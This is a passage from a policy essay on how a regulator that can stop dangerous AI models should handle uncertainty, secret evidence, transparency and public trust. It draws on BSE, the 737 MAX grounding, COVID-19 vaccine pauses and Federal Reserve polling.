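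Being candid about the evidence does even less harm when the developer can switch the model off. In either case, people who could lose something because of an order deserve to know how strong the evidence is, regardless of how that affects compliance.

Agencies can also exaggerate doubt. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), under pressure from the Trump administration, replaced a web page saying that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that science could not rule it out. Robert Böhm and colleagues showed the versions to 2,989 American adults, according to LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines*. Those who read the new page were more worried about side effects, less willing to have vaccines and less trusting of the CDC. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine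 scepticism* (2026) adds that the researchers accept openness about doubt but want it to be in proportion to the evidence. A company fighting a stop order has a strong incentive to exaggerate doubt, and officials who fear blame for a mistaken order may also exaggerate it.

### Publishing the reasons without publishing the argument

An agency can publish its reasons for a decision, and it can also let people watch it decide. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) compared the two in experiments with written scenarios about decisions in schools. People were more willing to accept how officials had decided when they learned the reasons. But they were about as accepting when officials met behind closed doors and carefully explained their decision afterwards as when officials met in full view. Full openness increased acceptance further only if the meeting showed people arguing respectfully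 and rationally, which many real meetings do not. The abstract of the 2014 version, in The Living Library's *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, calls the idea of a simple positive link between transparency and legitimacy naïve.

In a 2010 experiment by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen in the Netherlands, people who read more of a local council's minutes thought it less competent than people who read none. His later experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea found weak effects of transparency on trust, which were sometimes negative, especially in South Korea. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016) argue in *Transparency and Trust in Government* that such averages hide differences between people who start with different attitudes and levels of political knowledge. Reading the minutes may dismay someone who imagines that officials decide by calm calculation but pleasantly surprise a cynic.

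Publishing reasons can backfire when lives are at stake. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that transparency does less for legitimacy when a decision trades human life or well-being against something else. Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life, and officials who publish their reasons reveal that they have done so. An AI agency that weighed harms as the German court required of the European Central Bank would be making this kind of trade. It should still publish its reasoning, because a court may require it and people who lose access to the model cannot challenge what they have not seen.

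The best evidence of how openness affects officials comes from the Federal Reserve. Its interest rate committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993, after pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of every meeting were in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that members who expected publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

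Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it. In the part of the meeting where members debated interest rates, the average member afterwards spoke 30 percent more words and cited 45 percent more numbers, but asked 29 percent fewer questions and made 16 percent fewer separate statements. Members had apparently begun to read prepared remarks instead of talking to each other.

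Some of this may have other causes, since the economy changed and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, because newcomers have more reputation to build. After 1993 the newcomers brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy. In the debate on interest rates, they interrupted less and used less dissenting language. But their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up the newcomers' topics more than before, which suggests that better preparation made the newcomers more useful. Hansen and colleagues conclude that this benefit was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

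An AI agency should worry more than the Fed does about losing dissent, because the person who notices that a frightening test result comes from a faulty test may well be the most junior person in the room. The Bank of England has a compromise that might help that person speak up. After eight years, it publishes transcripts of the meetings where members state their positions and vote, but not of the earlier meetings where they try out ideas. An AI agency could do the same and put written dissents in the evidence file, so that testers could raise ideas that turn out to be wrong without having them published.

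### Trusted or trustworthy?

Nearly all these experiments measure how much people trust an institution, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks this is the wrong target. In the 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, she argued that trust is valuable only when people place it well. It is a mistake to trust a swindler or to distrust an honest doctor. An institution should therefore try to be trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable, and give people good evidence for judging whether it is.

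O'Neill also doubts that transparency provides this evidence by itself. An agency can publish 10,000 pages that nobody can sort, and officials who know that everyone will read their words may write evasively, rather as Greenspan feared. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Information that people can check, such as a test of Osprey 3 that outsiders can repeat, helps them more than a promise of openness, and so does a chance to question whoever gave the information.

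Hardly anyone will repeat the test. The woman who lost her painkiller could not have checked the hospital records even if the regulator had posted them all online, but she can benefit if someone who can check them, such as the manufacturer's statisticians or a rival research group, wants to find a mistake. An agency that nobody trusts may lose its powers even if it is trustworthy, so agencies cannot ignore public opinion altogether. O'Neill's argument still implies that an agency should publish a candid notice even if it scores five points lower on trust than a misleading one.

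### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Her approach is hardest to follow when checking the evidence would spread the danger. Suppose a model has given testers working instructions for making a virus more contagious. Anyone confirming that they work would need to read them, but the agency cannot post them online. The US government has already withheld evidence for an AI restriction from the public, in the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

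Usually only part of an agency's evidence is dangerous to publish. The agency can name the kind of harm, the number of attempts and successes, the legal limit and the testers' qualifications without revealing how to cause the harm. Nguyen and colleagues propose sorting findings into public ratings, details that only the developer sees and classified details of what the model can do. They want these categories defined before the first secret finding, because undefined national security labels get applied to more and more information. Developers may welcome the middle category because it could also hide findings that are merely embarrassing.

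The other remedies let someone outside the agency see the rest of the file. The US government tried this in 2011, after two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. A board of outside scientists read the unpublished papers and advised leaving out the methods. In March 2012 the board read revised versions, heard a classified briefing and changed its mind, unanimously on one paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The public could not fully judge his complaint, but it learned how many of the experts had disagreed, which announcing only the decision would have concealed.

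A judge can also examine secret evidence and cancel the order, but this is risky because the judge hears only one side. In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The applications went to a secret court where nobody spoke for Page. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to argue for the excluded person, but the advocate generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with that person.

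An AI developer is in a better position than Page was. It owns the model and can usually see what the testers saw, so its lawyers could contest the evidence in a closed courtroom. That protects the company more than its users, since the company might settle quietly to keep the finding out of the news. American courts have also pushed the government to rely on evidence it can disclose. After the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval site, a federal appeals court held in 2014 that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it declined to consider the classified evidence and decided on the public record. An agency issuing a stop order should try to publish enough evidence for the order to stand without the secret part.

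An agency can delay publishing evidence that will later become harmless. Security researchers at Google normally give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details, and an agency could likewise publish how Osprey 3 broke into the copy of the bank once banks had fixed the weakness. But a recipe for a virus may never become safe to publish. Delay can also keep outsiders waiting for years. They learned only in 2014, from the Fed's transcripts, how worried some members had still been about inflation in September 2008, when the committee left interest rates unchanged the day after Lehman Brothers failed. Ben Bernanke, who chaired that meeting, had left office by the time the transcripts came out.

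| Remedy | What the public can verify | How officials can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered disclosure | That the published result is over the legal limit | They classify weak or embarrassing evidence along with the dangerous part |
| Cleared reviewers | That named outsiders read the file, and how many agreed | They pick friendly reviewers or control what the reviewers see |
| Confidential court review | That a judge upheld or cancelled the order, and any reasons the judge can publish | They leave out facts that weaken their case, especially if nobody argues the other side |
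| Release after a delay | Eventually, whether officials told the truth | They extend the delay, or alter the file before releasing it |

Simple measures could partly prevent some of these abuses. The legislature, including the opposition, could choose the reviewers, who could be allowed to publish one sentence on whether the public summary is fair. To prevent tampering, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence file on the day of the order. This is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing useful about a long file's contents, but changing even one word of the file changes the code, so anyone could later confirm that the released file was the original. The fingerprint cannot show that the file was complete or correct, so the reviewers would still have to read it.

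The agency could publish the summary and the fingerprint within hours, but reviewers might need a week and a court longer. A law could therefore make an order that depends on secret evidence expire sooner, say after 14 days instead of 60, unless the reviewers have read the file and confirmed that the evidence meets the published threshold.

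## Acting too late, acting too soon, and changing course

An agency can let outsiders check all its evidence and still misjudge the danger. If it restricts a product too late, people suffer harm that it could have prevented. If it restricts a harmless product, people lose something useful and are no safer. An agency that lowers its threshold for acting will make fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second, unless it also gets better evidence.

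### Reassurance about British beef

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. The disease destroyed the brains of cattle, which caught it from feed containing the remains of other cattle. The government banned such feed in July 1988. Seven months later, scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that BSE was most unlikely to harm people, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. In June 1989 ministers announced a ban on brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs in human food, which took effect that November.

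In public, ministers kept to the first half of Southwood's advice. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. On 20 March 1996 he told the House of Commons that ten people under 42 had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

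A 30-month inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. He said that constant reassurances, made despite growing fears of a danger to health, had misled the public, according to The Independent. Ministers had believed that the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic, and the inquiry did not conclude that they had lied. But an MP told the Commons that ministers had known since February 1988 of civil servants' concerns about a link to human health and had not shared them with the public, according to Hansard (2001). Dorrell called his own statement a mistake on the day the inquiry reported, according to the BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

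The reassurance also weakened the government's precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who hears that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to make sure all the spinal cord is removed, and inspectors found in 1995 that many slaughterhouses were breaking the rules. The inquiry concluded that people had applied the protective measures less rigorously because they did not believe human lives depended on them. When the announcement came, many people felt betrayed by the government, much as the Cumbrian sheep farmers had after the failed three-week forecast.

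The restrictions were better than what ministers said about them. Both bans came years before anyone knew of a human case, and they probably saved many lives. If Gummer and Dorrell had said that the risk was probably small but that nobody could rule it out, they would have had much less to retract in 1996. The inquiry's members wrote that "uncertainty can justify action" and told advisory committees not to soften their assessments for fear of alarming the public.

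### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Both times, MCAS had reacted to a false reading from a single sensor.

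After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 its specialists estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. Boeing was already rewriting the software, and the FAA was relying on it to finish before another crash.

The Ethiopian flight crashed on 10 March. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said his agency's review provided no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, hours after Canada did, once satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Elwell's argument that regulators should wait for data was respectable, but waiting for proof left passengers at risk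 if he was wrong, and two new aircraft of the same type had already crashed within five months, minutes after take-off.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineers and managers but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". American law lets the FAA delegate much of its inspection work to the manufacturer's employees. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts. Democratic staff wrote the report, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes, but the criticism was not only partisan, since an international panel that included the FAA had concluded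 in October 2019 that the agency's staff did not know enough about MCAS to assess it properly.

Delegation can make an agency slow as well as lenient, because the people who know most about the fault work for the company that a restriction would hurt.

### Two vaccine pauses

In March 2021 many European governments paused use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. On 10 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA) knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022, *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*). The EMA said this was no more than one would expect in the general population. On 18 March it said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed within days, after a pause of about a week. Denmark kept its pause in place and dropped the vaccine permanently on 14 April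 (Fortune, 2021).

German regulators had found a more alarming pattern than the total of 30 clots showed. They had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million recipients, when they would have expected about one. If the true average were one, seven or more cases would occur by chance only about once in 12,000 times. In April the EMA listed unusual clots combined with a low platelet count as a very rare side effect.

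On 13 April US agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine "out of an abundance of caution" (Advisory Board, 2021), after six women among about 6.8 million recipients had developed the same kind of clot. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later, with a warning about the risk to women under 50. By then they knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal.

Whether a pause like this saves lives depends on who is waiting for the vaccine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people wait one week longer and 1 in 500 of them catches COVID-19 that week. If the disease kills 1 in 100 of those infected, as it might among older people, the delay leads to 20 deaths. If it kills 1 in 5,000, as among the young, the delay leads to fewer than one. Suppose also that the vaccine causes a dangerous clot in 1 in 100,000 recipients, and that a fifth of these patients die. Vaccinating the million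 would then cause two deaths. On these figures, the pause causes more deaths than it prevents among older people, but it saves lives among the young if they can get a different vaccine afterwards.

An age limit would therefore have done most of the good with less harm, though officials needed time to learn who was at risk. Jain and Lorgelly found that 12 of 28 countries restricted the vaccine to older people from April. South Africa had no other vaccine when it paused Johnson & Johnson's. According to Absolutely Maybe's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, the country's vaccination programme lost two weeks as a large wave of infections was starting.

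### Did the pauses put people off?

The evidence gives little support to either of two opposing predictions about how the pauses would affect confidence in COVID-19 vaccines. Critics predicted that the pauses would frighten people away from all the vaccines. According to Fortune, President Biden and his health officials claimed that people would gain confidence from seeing the government put safety first.

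Jain and Lorgelly compared the 19 countries that paused AstraZeneca's vaccine and then resumed it with 9 that never paused. They measured how vaccination changed in each group, so that lasting differences between the countries would not distort the result. The share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine ended up 0.5 percentage points lower in the countries that paused, a difference that chance could easily explain. But with only 28 countries, the figures are also consistent with a true fall of around 5 points.

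Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, used a similar method on survey answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries. The share who thought they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 6.8 points more in countries that suspended the vaccine than in the others. The researchers recruited people through Facebook until 28 March, days after most countries had resumed using the vaccine. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found a rise of 4 points that was mostly confined to the first week.

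| Source | Comparison | Change linked to the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Lorgelly | 19 countries that paused, 9 that did not | First doses 0.5 points lower, within chance |
| Agosti and colleagues | People in countries that suspended the vaccine and in others | Hesitancy 6.8 points higher |
| *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* | The weeks before and after the suspension | Hesitancy 4 points higher, mostly for a week |

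These results are compatible if the pause alarmed people briefly and most of them got vaccinated anyway. Another explanation is that Europe was short of vaccine that spring, so a clinic could lose some willing patients and still use every dose. Comparing countries may also hide part of the effect. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, tracked opinion daily in eight countries and found that acceptance fell in several of them, partly in response to suspensions elsewhere. If a French suspension worries people in a country that did not pause, the difference between the two countries understates the harm.

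The American evidence is weaker because the pause covered the whole country at once. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2021) found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy, though people who were already hesitant worried more about safety. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) used surveys and found that the hesitant share of unvaccinated people rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then levelled off. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the people keenest to get vaccinated kept leaving the unvaccinated group.

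Advisory Board reports that average daily vaccinations fell by about 13 percent in a week, from 3.38 million doses to 2.95 million. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* attributes the slowdown to the pause and estimates that it left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June. That estimate depends on a model of how vaccination would have gone without the pause. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no effect on people's intentions to get vaccinated and attributed the slowdown to a shortage of unvaccinated people who were eager for a shot.

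The damage to the paused vaccines themselves is clearer. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, among women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to be vaccinated, the share willing to take Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fell from 46 percent to 17 percent within a week. A study summarised on VoxEU used Italy's four-day suspension of AstraZeneca's vaccine as a natural experiment. AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccinations had followed the same pattern before the suspension, but afterwards AstraZeneca's fell to 60 percent below their earlier trend. Similarly, if an agency stops a developer's model for a week, the developer could lose customers for much longer, even if the agency finds nothing wrong.

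### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In his 1993 paper blaming conflicts over risk on a loss of trust, Slovic also argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He had asked 103 students how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a local nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, and bad news had much stronger effects than good news. He explained that an accident is a definite event that makes the news, while another safe day is not, and that people give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. He also argued that distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust an agency avoid dealing with it and assume the worst about what it does.

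The only piece of good news that had a strong effect on many of Slovic's students was the creation of a board of local citizens with the legal power to shut the plant down.

Later research limits Slovic's claim. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) repeated the exercise with 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people with firm views for or against the food interpreted events to suit those views. Bad news clearly outweighed good news only among people in the middle. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the asymmetry was stronger for specific events than for general policies, and stronger for nuclear power than for medicines. Slovic had mostly compared specific bad events with routine good management, so he may have overstated the difference.

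All these researchers asked people to predict their own reactions. The vaccine pauses actually happened, and their effects on willingness to be vaccinated were mostly small or brief. Agosti and colleagues also tracked trust in governments, the EU, drug companies and healthcare systems. Trust was lowest a few days before the AstraZeneca suspensions and then steadied or rose slightly. The timing alone cannot show that the suspensions stopped the decline, but it doesn't fit the idea that admitting a danger must destroy trust.

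### What repairs trust

Most experiments on repairing trust study trust in individuals rather than agencies. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed students a job interview with an accountant accused of getting a client's taxes wrong. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of cheating, presumably because an apology confirmed that she was dishonest. Denial backfired if evidence of guilt then came out, so an agency that hid something cannot safely deny it.

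Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues (2006) used a game in which players could pass money to a partner who might keep it. Players who had lost money trusted the partner again after a run of fair behaviour. If the partner had also lied to them, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology, a promise and fair behaviour. *When Talk Is Cheap* (2002), by William Bottom and colleagues, reports a similar game in which explanations helped somewhat after a betrayal, but giving something up to make amends helped more.

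Reform seems to earn the most trust when nobody has forced it. In Japanese experiments by Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe (2005), readers trusted a company more after a scandal if it had volunteered for outside monitoring and penalties, but not if others had imposed them. British ministers set up the Food Standards Agency after the BSE crisis, and Just Food credited it with the independent and straightforward advice that had been missing. In November 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. By then the plane had been grounded for eight months and the agency was under heavy pressure from Congress. The FAA would probably have gained more trust by doing this after the first crash.

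The one test involving a real regulator is Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, which compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey just before or just after the EMA's announcement of 18 March. Willingness to be vaccinated was almost 50 points higher among those who answered after it. The estimate rests on about 130 people, and the plausible range runs from 14 to 93 points. Governments also brought the vaccine back within hours, so the effect of the announcement can't be separated from the effect of their actions. The study is decent evidence that an announcement can help, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

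An agency that made an honest mistake about a risk, as many central banks did about inflation in 2021, should therefore explain it, apologise and volunteer for outside checks. If the agency also misled people, the experiments suggest it is much less likely to regain trust.

### Lifting a restriction

When an agency imposes a restriction, it should say at the same time what would end it. Otherwise the company does not know what to fix, and officials can keep adding conditions or give in to pressure. The order against Osprey 3, the fictional model that could break into banks, had an end date but no test for ending it earlier. The agency could have promised to lift the order as soon as the model retook the test it had failed and succeeded in no more than 20 of 200 break-in attempts.

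That promise would cause trouble if the model stayed close to the limit. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10 percent will exceed 20 successes in about 44 percent of tests by chance. The agency might lift the order in March and impose it again in April even though nothing had changed. If the agency required no more than 10 successes before lifting the order, a model at the 10 percent limit would pass only about 1 percent of the time. Larkfield, the developer, could fairly object that its rivals have to meet only the looser limit. Running several thousand attempts would measure the true rate precisely enough to use nearly the same limit for everyone, but the test would take longer.

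The FAA handled the end of the 737 MAX grounding better than the beginning. In August 2020 it published its proposed requirements for public comment. MCAS would compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and pilots would have to train in a simulator. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, flew the aircraft in September. That month US, Canadian, Brazilian and EU authorities met in London to review the pilot training, according to Good Morning America. Boeing had repeatedly predicted an earlier return, but the FAA refused to set a date and lifted the grounding on 18 November, after 20 months. European regulators did their own review and waited until January 2021, which suggests that they no longer relied on the FAA's judgment.

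Interim findings help people follow a long investigation and let critics point out mistakes before the final report. House investigators held their first hearing on the 737 MAX in May 2019, two months after the grounding, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*. They published preliminary findings in *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* in March 2020, six months before the final report. Interim findings should include the questions that are still open. On 18 March 2021 the EMA recommended AstraZeneca's vaccine but said it could not rule out a link to rare blood clots, so it did not have to contradict itself when it confirmed the link in April.

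When an agency changes its advice, it has to say what new evidence led to the change. In January 2021 Germany's vaccine advisers recommended AstraZeneca's vaccine only for people under 65, because the trials had included few older people. In early March they extended it to all adults after British data showed that it worked in older people. At the end of the month they limited it to people aged 60 and over, because blood clots after vaccination had turned up mostly in younger recipients. Each decision had a good reason, but someone who heard only the age limits could easily have concluded that the advisers were guessing.

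The new facts also have to reach the people who use the product. Salmon and colleagues found 30 people who had taken Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after the pause, and 22 percent of them said nobody had told them about the clots. Thirty people are too few for a reliable percentage, but even a few such cases are embarrassing, because the pause was lifted on the condition that people be warned.

An investigation afterwards is of little use if nobody reads it. The Phillips report on BSE ran to 16 volumes. Less than a year after it came out, a member of the inquiry, the pathologist Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, complained that the officials handling Britain's foot-and-mouth outbreak had overlooked its lessons and that it risked becoming a "£26m doorstop", according to Just Food. A law could require a short summary and give the agency 90 days to reply to each recommendation. Investigators may also have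 to leave some questions open. On the day the Phillips report came out, the government ordered a separate scientific study of the origin of BSE (Hansard, 2000).

### Precaution or false alarm?

Some restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary, and reviewers need to judge them by what officials knew at the time. In February 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, and tests showed that more than 200 others had caught it. In March the US government decided to vaccinate the whole country, but no epidemic came. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the program because the vaccine appeared to cause paralysis in roughly 1 in 100,000 recipients.

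*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's investigation of the vaccination programme for the government, criticised officials for being too confident on thin evidence, though not for taking the threat seriously. The officials had decided in a single step to make the vaccine and to use it, when they could have made it first and waited to see if the disease spread. They also had not settled in advance what would make them reconsider. The programme was not a restriction, but the same criticisms would apply to a stop order.

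The AstraZeneca suspensions were better justified. Regulators had a strong statistical signal, at least in Germany, and they paused for days while the EMA reviewed the evidence. The danger turned out to be real, but a short pause would have been reasonable even if the seven German cases had been a coincidence. The main criticism is that the suspensions covered older people, who were at much greater risk from COVID-19 than from clots.

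It is hard to assess an agency's judgment from one unnecessary stop, and easier from several. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 in every 100 AI models have a dangerous fault. An emergency test correctly flags nine of these but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 sound models. If the agency stops every flagged model, half of its stops will turn out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example of a stop before a hearing, stopping at once was worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 40 percent. Each flagged model here has a 50 percent chance of a fault, so the stops are justified by that threshold.

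A careless agency might use a test that flags 27 of the sound models, or 30 percent. Only a quarter of its stops would uncover a fault, which is too few to justify the stops. The two agencies look alike after one mistaken stop, but after 20 stops the careful agency should have found about ten faults and the careless one about five. A careful agency would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding five or fewer.

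This works only if investigators can establish afterwards whether the fault existed, which was impossible in the example of the twenty delays. The agency should also publish in advance the share of its stops it expects to be unnecessary, so that it can't later call any record a success. Reviewers also need a list of cases in which the agency considered a stop and decided against it. That list would have included the FAA's decision in December 2018 to keep the 737 MAX flying, which would have looked like a good decision until the second crash in March 2019.

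## Measuring whether public support lasts

Reviewers may need to examine 20 stop orders to tell a careful agency from a careless one, but lawmakers could take away an agency's powers after the third order if enough voters want them to. An agency therefore has to know whether people who dislike one of its orders would still let it issue the next one, but few polls measure this.

### What to ask and what to count

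The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira ask Americans whether it might be better to do away with the Supreme Court if it started making many decisions that most people disagreed with. Someone who hates the latest ruling can still say no, so the question is a fair measure of diffuse support. An AI agency could adapt it to a case like the suspension of Osprey 3, the fictional model that could break into banks.

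| Question | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Do you approve of the order to suspend Osprey 3? | Specific support |
| If the agency made several decisions that most people disagreed with, should it lose its power to stop AI models? | Diffuse support |
| If the order cost you a tool you use at work, would you go along with it, complain, or look for a way around it? | Decision acceptance |
| Who should decide whether a model is too dangerous: the agency, ministers, judges or the companies? | Whether people would prefer another body |
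| If outside reviewers found that half of the agency's tests were faulty, would you trust it less? | Whether trust depends on performance |

The best-known polls on central banks use vaguer questions. The Bank of England asks people how satisfied they are with the way it sets interest rates to control inflation, which measures specific support. Gallup asks Americans how much confidence they have in the Federal Reserve's chair to do the right thing for the economy, so the answers mix views of the office and of the person holding it. Comparing trust in two decision-makers can be more informative. In a January 2026 poll (YouGov 2026), 48 percent of Americans wanted lower interest rates and only 3 percent wanted higher ones. President Trump was demanding lower rates, but people still trusted the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, more than Trump to set them.

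Small changes in a survey's wording or method can shift its results in ways that look like changes in opinion. The Bank of England (2026) warns against comparing its recent results with those from before May 2020, when its survey moved online. In the first online survey, the "don't know" option appeared only if someone tried to skip a question, and far fewer people chose it than before. The Bank changed pollsters again in August 2026. An agency that has to change its method should run the old and new surveys side by side at least once.

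Whether people obey a restriction is a useful check on what they tell pollsters, but only if they could easily disobey it, for example by running an AI model they have already downloaded.

Court cases are hard to interpret because they cover only the orders that someone challenged. Suppose an agency issues 40 orders, companies challenge ten, and judges uphold nine. Those rulings are weak evidence about the other 30 orders. The companies may have thought those orders were sound, or found that a lawsuit would cost more than obeying. Reviewers could assess the unchallenged orders by examining a random sample of them.

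A change of government is a harder test of diffuse support. British Conservatives opposed the Bank of England's independence in 1998, accepted it in 2000 and kept it when they returned to office in 2010. Also in 2010, ministers planned to abolish the HFEA, the embryo regulator, and divide its work among other bodies. They dropped the plan in 2013 after most respondents to a consultation opposed it. An agency's survival does not prove that the wider public cares about it, because the patients and doctors who deal with it may save it on their own.

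The Fed's powers have so far survived a harsher attack. In December 2025 Trump wrote that nobody who disagreed with him would ever chair the Fed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate confirms Trump pick Warsh as chairman of the Federal Reserve* (2026). The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation and dropped it in April 2026 after a Republican senator blocked the vote on Powell's successor. The Senate then confirmed Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, 54 to 45, according to Texas Public Radio's *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as next chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026). But Warsh has only one of the 12 votes on interest rates, and Powell kept another by staying on the board.

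Kohn regards appointments as a proper way for elected politicians to control a central bank over time, so a new chair is not in itself a sign of lost support. Better signs to count are officials dismissed before their terms end, powers or money that lawmakers take away, and decisions that a new head reverses without new evidence.

### Central banks from the financial crisis to 2026

The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, asks people whether they tend to trust the European Central Bank (ECB). About half of people in the euro area said they did before the 2008 financial crisis, but only about a third did by 2014. Michael Ehrmann, Michel Soudan and Livio Stracca (2013) studied the first years of this decline in *Explaining European Union Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank in Normal and Crisis Times*. They attributed most of it to the worsening economy,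 a wider loss of trust in European institutions, and the troubles of commercial banks, with which people associated the ECB.

Support for the euro held up much better. *The diverging effect of austerity policies on trust in the European Central Bank and support for the euro* attributes the difference to the ECB's role in the "troika", the institutions that oversaw bailouts of indebted countries and the unpopular spending cuts that came with them. If this is right, an agency can lose trust by helping to enforce someone else's policy, even if it does its own job reasonably well.

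Quantitative easing is less likely to have caused the loss of trust in the ECB, because trust began to recover around the time the bank's largest bond purchases started in 2015. The timing fits better in the United States, where Gallup (2025) found that confidence in the Fed's chair was about the same before and after the crash of autumn 2008, but then fell by ten points in three years while the Fed was buying bonds. Unemployment also stayed high in those years, so the polling data cannot establish that the purchases caused the fall.

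| April of | Fed chair | Confident | No opinion | Confident, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Alan Greenspan | 74% | 10% | 82% |
| 2009 | Ben Bernanke | 49% | 17% | 58% |
| 2012 | Ben Bernanke | 39% | 15% | 46% |
| 2016 | Janet Yellen | 38% | 26% | 52% |
| 2020 | Jerome Powell | 58% | 11% | 65% |
| 2023 | Jerome Powell | 36% | 9% | 40% |
| 2025 | Jerome Powell | 37% | 14% | 43% |

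Among people who had an opinion, Yellen was 12 points ahead of Powell. Their overall figures were closer, at 38 and 36 percent, because a quarter of Americans had no opinion of her. Each 2025 figure has a margin of error of about four points, so two such polls have to differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Powell's fall from 58 to 36 percent is well above that threshold, but his change from 2023 to 2025 is below it.

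Public support for Powell fell during the worst inflation in 40 years, which the Fed had failed to predict. For most of 2021 its officials called the rise in prices "transitory". That June their median forecast for 2022 inflation was 2.1 percent, but the actual figure was nearly 6 percent. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 4 percent, but it reached 11.1 percent in October 2022. Some of the error was bad luck, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices after both forecasts. But American consumer prices had already risen by 7 percent in the year before the invasion.

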